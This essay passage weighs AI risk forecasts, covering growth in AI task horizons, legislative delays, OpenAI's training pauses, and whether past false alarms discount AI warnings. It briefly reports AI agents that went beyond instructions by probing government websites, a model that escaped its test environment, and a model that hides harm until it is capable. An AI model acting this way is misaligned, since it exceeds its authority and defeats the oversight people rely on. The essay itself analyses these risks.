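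The Ebola row shows that a response can succeed after several doublings if the quantity starts far enough below the catastrophic level. With a lag of five doublings, people have to act by the time the quantity reaches 1/32 of that level. For a time horizon of one working month, 1/32 is about five hours, which the best models reached in late 2025. If one month is the dangerous level and the current pace continues, a law with an 18-month delay is already too late to prevent models from reaching it.

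That delay comes from the draft SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House of Representatives outlined in November 2026. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call it the strongest of three serious bills before Congress, but say its biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would start only after 18 months. If the bill passed today, the horizon could grow from 40 hours to 1,280, or nearly eight working months, before those measures started. If passing it took another year, the horizon would grow more than 300-fold before then. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would grow only sixfold in 18 months, to about six working weeks. At either pace, lawmakers are writing rules for systems quite different from today's.

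Another year is a plausible guess. House members published a 269-page draft law on AI in early June (Axios, *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Two parts of the SAFE AI Act would make up for some of the delay. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes this power as one for "serious and immediate" danger, so it would help only if officials recognised the danger in time. The government could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, which would lengthen the doubling time and give every later response a better chance of working.

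Other measures are already in force or close to it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on the most powerful models. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. They also say the Trump administration now, in effect, approves advanced models before release. Governments can therefore act within weeks when they don't need a new law.

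### OpenAI's pauses

Companies can act even faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped some uses of its models in research immediately after the Hugging Face incident. It then halted reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run. It also began to monitor far more of its training, which uses computing equal to roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. If staff can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are supposed to stop the activity.

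OpenAI had also written some of its rules in advance. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's existing safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. Deciding on a trigger beforehand saves much of the time people would otherwise spend arguing about whether to act.

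OpenAI paused training again from 20 September to 1 October, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Days later, it delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. A company official told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

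The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, so they could have delayed a dangerous level by at most that long. At 3.6 months per doubling, the horizon grows by 17% in 25 days. The pauses were far more useful if the safeguards OpenAI built during them keep working as models improve. The second pause came only weeks after the first, and OpenAI expects to need more.

These responses followed visible incidents that did limited damage. Companies can correct many problems this way, but only ones that show up in a mild form first. A model that behaved well until it could do serious harm would give companies no such incident to react to.

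### Rivalry between companies and countries

A pause by one company may delay the danger only briefly, or not at all. If the leading company is two months ahead of its closest rival and stops for three months, the rival reaches the dangerous level two months later than the leader would have. If the companies are level, the pause causes no delay, and the company that paused loses customers.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman discussed a joint pause with rivals, but that agreement might be hard to reach. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later proposal that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing agreed levels of capability. The proposal does not yet define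 those levels.

Companies also have reasons to prefer weak rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft law Anthropic circulated to lawmakers put the company's business interests ahead of safety. ARI (2026) and other advocacy groups argued in a letter to the Senate that voluntary measures go only as far as companies allow, and asked for binding standards.

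Rivalry between countries is harder to manage, because no government can impose rules on both sides. In September, President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.

The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join. A company that gave up CFCs could then expect its competitors to do the same. But the companies had substitutes to sell, and CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Nobody has a safe substitute for powerful AI that would stop a country from worrying about falling behind. OpenAI paused twice despite the disadvantage, so rivalry doesn't rule out correction, but it makes long pauses much less likely than short ones.

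### Slow adoption as a safeguard

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has much more time than AI's doubling times suggest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI itself from the slower process of building products and learning to use them within organisations. American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Regulation and caution slow adoption further in work where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine.

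If AI changes the world only as fast as organisations adopt it, the doubling time that matters may be several years. With a doubling time of three years, an 18-month delay allows growth of only about 40%. AI has so far had no large effect on total output or employment, which fits this view.

Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project disagreed in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). They argued that people had taken up AI unusually quickly, including in supposedly cautious professions such as medicine and law, and that AI could speed up its own development without waiting for the rest of the economy.

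The incidents of 2026 add a more direct objection. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the model that escaped from OpenAI's test environment was unreleased. It therefore did its damage before any customer could adopt it. AI companies also adopt their own models almost at once, as Anthropic has done with Claude in its research, and criminals can use a model without redesigning a factory.

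Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that having a capability is different from having the power to use it, and that defenders will use AI too. The incidents so far support them, since none came close to a catastrophe. But their historical evidence is about how technologies spread through an economy. It gives good reason to expect years of warning before AI replaces most workers, and much less reason to expect years of warning before a danger that starts inside an AI company.

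## What past false alarms say about a new warning

Many people reject warnings about AI without examining any of the four premises. They point out that most earlier warnings of catastrophe, including the famous ones based on exponential growth, were wrong, and they expect the warnings about AI to be wrong too. If this argument works, it saves a lot of effort, because people can use it to judge a new warning on the day it appears.

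### The case for a discount

The computer scientist Ben Recht, in *The Doom Franchise* (2026), compares current forecasts of AI doom to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* and the World3 model, saying they all rely on exponentials, which "quickly blow up over time". Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) predicted that history would prove Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI would kill everyone, "just as wrong as Ehrlich". The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) claims more broadly that "dire predictions have accompanied every so-called dangerous advance". Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, adds that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. On recent benchmarks, though, forecasters mostly erred by expecting too little progress.

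The political scientist John Mueller (2026) gives a longer list of past alarms in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. The list starts with a British prime minister who said after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. It then moves to Hans Morgenthau, a prominent scholar of international politics, who wrote in 1979 that nothing could prevent a nuclear world war.

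Neither warning was clearly a false alarm. The next war came and killed tens of millions of Europeans, though European civilisation survived. Morgenthau was wrong to call nuclear war inevitable, but its absence doesn't show that the danger was small. If the risk had been 1% a year, the world would have had a 64% chance of getting through 45 years of Cold War without a nuclear war.

The argument that past alarms have always failed, so this one will too, is also an extrapolation. *Memetic Judo #1*, an essay on how to answer this argument, calls it a valid but weak point that naively extends a historical trend. Someone who distrusts extrapolated trends in AI progress should be a little wary of it for the same reason.

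Others draw the opposite lesson from history. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists dangers that people worried about too little, including tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin. He also admits that people on the other side of the debate argue just as badly. They often mention that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. This example shows only that experts are sometimes wrong about what is impossible.

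Some people who worry about AI see *The Limits to Growth* as a model for their own position. In notes from 2013, one of them wrote that both causes concerned a threat on a scale the world had never faced, which could arrive with little notice, and that critics often misrepresented the book. All of this is true, but a warning that critics misrepresent can still be wrong.

### How far false alarms weaken a warning

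Suppose a source warns in 90% of dangerous cases and in 30% of safe ones. Bayes' rule in odds form gives the effect of a warning:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of a warning if there is danger / chance of a warning if there is none)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 90/30 = 3. If one case in ten is dangerous, the odds of danger before the warning are 1 to 9. The warning multiplies them by 3, giving odds of 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%. A warning from this source therefore makes danger two and a half times as likely, even though three out of four of its warnings are false.

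The table shows what happens if the source warns more often in safe cases but still warns in 90% of dangerous ones. One case in ten is still dangerous.

| Chance of a warning in a safe case | Probability of danger after a warning | Probability of danger without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 14% | 2.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |

In the last row the warning provides no information, so a listener should go back to the original 10%, but no lower. A warning is evidence of safety only if the source warns more often in safe cases than in dangerous ones, and few sources do.

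A medical alarm can be worth acting on even when most such alarms are false. *The false alarm conundrum* describes a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. Among 1,000 wearers under 55, about two have the condition and the watch flags about 12, including those two, so about ten of the alarms are false. But an alarm raises the wearer's chance of having the condition from 0.2% to 17%, which is a good reason to see a doctor.

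The starting probability matters as much as the false alarms. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that a positive test means more in a patient who already has a rash and a fever, because the disease is more common among people with those symptoms. AI models have already broken into real computer systems, which is a symptom of a kind. Such incidents are probably more likely in a world where AI is heading for catastrophe, and if so, they should raise the estimate. But Ehrlich's false alarm in 1968 also followed symptoms, since India had just been through two years of drought and severe food shortages.

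Applying Bayes' rule also requires the source's track record. Ehrlich kept predicting disaster through decades of rising harvests, so another warning from him would have been little evidence of a real danger (a likelihood ratio close to one). His record is much weaker evidence about researchers who use other methods to study a different danger.

### Which warnings to count

The share of warnings in a collection that came true depends heavily on who collected them. People remember Ehrlich because he was spectacularly wrong, and few of them think about CFCs now that governments have dealt with the problem. Alexander points out that finding a failed alarm by looking for one tells us almost nothing, because everybody already knew that at least one existed. Collections of ignored warnings have the opposite bias, as in *Warnings*, Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy's book about experts whom people should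 have listened to. Bayesian Investor's review (2018) complains that only small parts of the book explain how to recognise a valuable warning in advance.

Three studies were more systematic. Green's *The Global Warming Alarm* (2011) examined alarms about human damage to the environment. Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms* examined cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a harmless activity. The sociologist Allan Mazur studied health scares in a book reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*.

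| Study | Source of the cases | Number of cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Literature search and suggestions from experts | 26 | None accurate |
| Mazur | A 1977 list of controversies from 1948 to 1971 | 31 | 18 valid, 13 not |
| Hansen and Tickner | Published claims of false alarms and over-regulation | 88 | 4 false alarms, about a third real risks, about a third undecided |

Green began with 71 suggested cases and kept those in which experts, politicians and the media had endorsed a forecast of human catastrophe and called for strong action. The warning about CFCs appears to meet these conditions. The resulting list contains no accurate forecasts, so the CFC warning must have been either left out or judged wrong, and either would be a reason to doubt the list.

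The statistician Andrew Gelman liked the general approach but thought it was poorly executed. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), Gelman, who had researched radon, objected to how the project scored the forecast that radon in homes causes lung cancer. The project had marked it as wrong in direction, which would mean that radon saves lives. Most experts believe radon causes several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States.

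Hansen and Tickner counted only four false alarms partly because they defined the term strictly. A government had to have acted on the warning, and scientists had to be highly confident that the risk did not exist. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism is plainly false, but it doesn't count because no government restricted the vaccine. Their study shows that many supposed false alarms were not false alarms, but it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 warnings are false.

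One of their four cases also shows that a false alarm can look sensible at the time. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected twelve soldiers at an American army base, and one died. Flu epidemics had struck the country in 1946, 1957 and 1968, so some scientists expected the next in about 1977. The government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some of them died as a result. An adviser had suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there was a clearer sign of danger.

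Mazur's sample is the fairest of the three, because another researcher had chosen the cases for being controversial, before anyone knew how many would turn out to be valid. More than half of the warnings were valid. They were more likely to be valid if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution, and less likely if they came from officials or campaigners or arrived amid many other health scares. The amount of publicity made no difference. AI warnings fit this pattern only partly, since some come from research organisations but they arrive alongside many others. Thirty-one health scares are too few, and too unlike AI, to support a firm conclusion about it.

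None of these studies isolates warnings based on exponential growth. A fair study of those warnings, which nobody seems to have done, could take every such forecast from a fixed set of journals, newspapers and government reports over, say, 1950 to 2000. The researchers would record what each one predicted, by when and on what conditions, and ask judges who didn't know the purpose of the study to score each forecast. Dangers that people averted would need their own category. The researchers would also need a list of disasters, to find out how many happened without a warning, because the share of false warnings alone doesn't give the likelihood ratio.

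Even Green's result is compatible with a serious risk. If each alarm had a 10% chance of being right, and they were independent, all 26 would fail about 6% of the time. So 26 failures are fairly good evidence against a rate of 10%, but they don't rule it out. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The best-known failures are also not independent, because Malthus, Ehrlich and the Club of Rome team all expected a growing population to run into limits on food or resources, and all three forecasts failed because technology improved.

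### Climate projections that held up

Green applied the argument from failed alarms to global warming, using the 26 cases to predict that warnings about it would prove to be another false alarm. We can now check at least part of that argument. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 with temperatures measured up to 2017. Ten agreed with the measured warming within the margin of error, four had predicted too much warming, and three had predicted too little.

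A climate projection combines physics with assumptions about future emissions, which depend on what people do. To test the physics separately, Hausfather and colleagues compared the warming with the change in forcing, which measures how far greenhouse gases and other influences have shifted the earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. They scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds about 3.7 watts:

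warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

Suppose a model predicted 0.8°C of warming from 1.6 extra watts per square metre, and the world actually warmed by 0.6°C from 1.2. The prediction was a third too high, but both pairs of numbers give 1.85°C per doubling of CO2. The modellers would have had the physics right but overestimated emissions. Judged by warming per doubling, 14 of the 17 projections agreed with observations.

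Some early successes were partly luck. Several climate models from the 1970s left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, which made them respond too strongly, but they also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too small. The two errors partly cancelled out.

World3 lacks the kind of foundation that climate models have in measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation. It also treats human behaviour as part of the model, so a critic can't replace one bad assumption about emissions with measured values and test the rest. Hayes notes in American Scientist that it lumps coal, iron and diamonds together as one resource, and pesticides and nuclear waste together as one pollutant. About a dozen people built World3 in a year or so, while several hundred have worked on climate models, in competing groups that check each other's work.

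The successful projections were about temperature, not the damage it causes, so they don't settle the harm premise. Nor is warming an exponential trend, as Recht implies. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds roughly the same amount of warming, and the temperature has risen almost in a straight line since 1970. The climate record shows that a long list of failed alarms can mislead people about a danger supported by better evidence, but it doesn't show that exponential forecasts can be trusted.

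AI forecasts are closer to World3 than to climate projections, since no reliable formula links computing power to what a model can do.

### Why no one remembers an extinction

Humanity has survived every predicted end of the world, but if it hadn't, nobody would be alive to record it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic shadow* that people who rely on the historical record will therefore underestimate how often catastrophes that kill all observers occur.

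If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced a 20% risk of extinction, people would survive on about 800 of them. All the survivors could say that no alarm about extinction had ever come true, and so could people on planets that were never in danger.

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this does not bias estimates based on the record. Adding 1,000 planets that face no risk to the example shows why someone might agree. At the start, a person who doesn't know which kind of planet they live on should think the chances are even. After the danger has passed, 1,000 safe planets and 800 dangerous ones still have people, so a survivor has a 56% chance of being on a safe one. If the danger came 20 times, only about 12 of the dangerous planets would still have people, and a survivor could be 99% sure of living on a safe one. Survival is therefore evidence of safety, provided that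 people may treat their own existence as evidence. Whether they may is the difficult philosophical question.

No AI system before the last few years could have killed everyone, so centuries of human survival provide almost no evidence about the risk from AI, whether or not there is a selection effect.

The selection effect also doesn't excuse failed forecasts of smaller disasters, because people would have survived to record them. A famine that killed hundreds of millions would have left billions of observers, and a rise in the price of tin would not have removed any. Ehrlich's predictions and the missed dates of the later World3 runs therefore count fully as failures.

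### What AI warnings share with the failed ones

Warnings about AI are better judged by whether they repeat the specific mistakes of failed forecasts than by whether they come with a detailed argument. Butterick, in *The collapse of complex societies*, reasonably sees a big difference between announcing an apocalypse and arguing that it follows from particular human decisions, but *The Limits to Growth* gave detailed arguments too.

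The most common mistake, from Malthus to Ehrlich, was to underestimate technology. People who warn about AI expect technology to improve very quickly, so this part of the record supports their continuation premise, but it counts against their no-correction premise. Edgy Optimist's *False Prophets of Doom* (2026) argues that forecasters must allow for people's long history of solving problems they have created. Someone who expects AI capabilities to double every few months while methods of controlling AI barely improve could be underestimating technology as Ehrlich did.

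Arguments from the time horizon also share World3's reliance on aggregates, since a single horizon covers very different kinds of work.

AI forecasters have stated their uncertainty better than earlier forecasters did. World3's team published no error bars, while METR gives an interval for each horizon. Ehrlich presented mass famine as a certainty, whereas many warnings about AI come with probabilities. Wennerberg quotes the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who gives perhaps a 20% chance that within a year misaligned AI will have killed or enslaved people or otherwise ended normal life. These probabilities come mostly from personal judgement, though, so they are less precise than they look.

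Mueller suspects that forecasters give probabilities to avoid ever being wrong. If nothing happens within a decade, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction can say that "they were 90 percent right". This is a fair complaint about a single forecast, but a series of forecasts is easier to test. If the risk were 20% every year, the world would have only an 11% chance of getting through ten years unharmed. If someone repeated Shlegeris's estimate each year until 2036 and no disaster occurred, that would be good evidence that the estimate was too high.

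Pessimists Archive quotes Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years the world has to go on before a forecaster admits that the reasoning was wrong. Anyone who keeps postponing a predicted disaster should have to answer that question. Some AI forecasters have at least published dates and graded their own predictions, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did for *AI 2027*.

People can make money by relieving a shortage of copper or grain, but AI companies make money by keeping the trend going. No one was making a comparable investment in bringing about the famines Ehrlich predicted. Recht calls the AI forecasts "design documents, not forecasts", because they describe what companies with enormous budgets are trying to build. Recht means this as a criticism, but those companies' efforts make the growth more likely to continue.

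### Why exponential growth feels implausible

People often dismiss a warning because its numbers sound absurd, but experiments give a reason to distrust that reaction. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people a pollution index that rose over five years from 3 to 7, 20, 55 and 148, and asked what it would be five years later. Continuing the pattern gives about 22,000. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither an explanation of exponential growth beforehand nor everyday experience with growing quantities helped.

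The error, known as exponential growth bias, also affects real decisions. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman found in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009) that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans tended to think coronavirus infections were growing by a similar number each day. Correcting this impression increased support for social distancing.

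The same habit could easily distort a person's view of AI. The best time horizon rose from about five hours in November 2025 to a reported 40 hours a year later. Someone who thinks in fixed steps would add another 35 hours a year and expect 110 hours by November 2028. If the horizon instead kept growing eightfold each year, it would reach 2,560 hours, more than a working year. That forecast may sound ridiculous next to 40 hours, but this is no evidence against it.

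Experiments in which participants had to continue a pattern are no evidence for a new warning, because nobody asked the participants whether the pattern would last. Von Foerster's team calculated the compounding correctly but was wrong about population because families had started to have fewer children.
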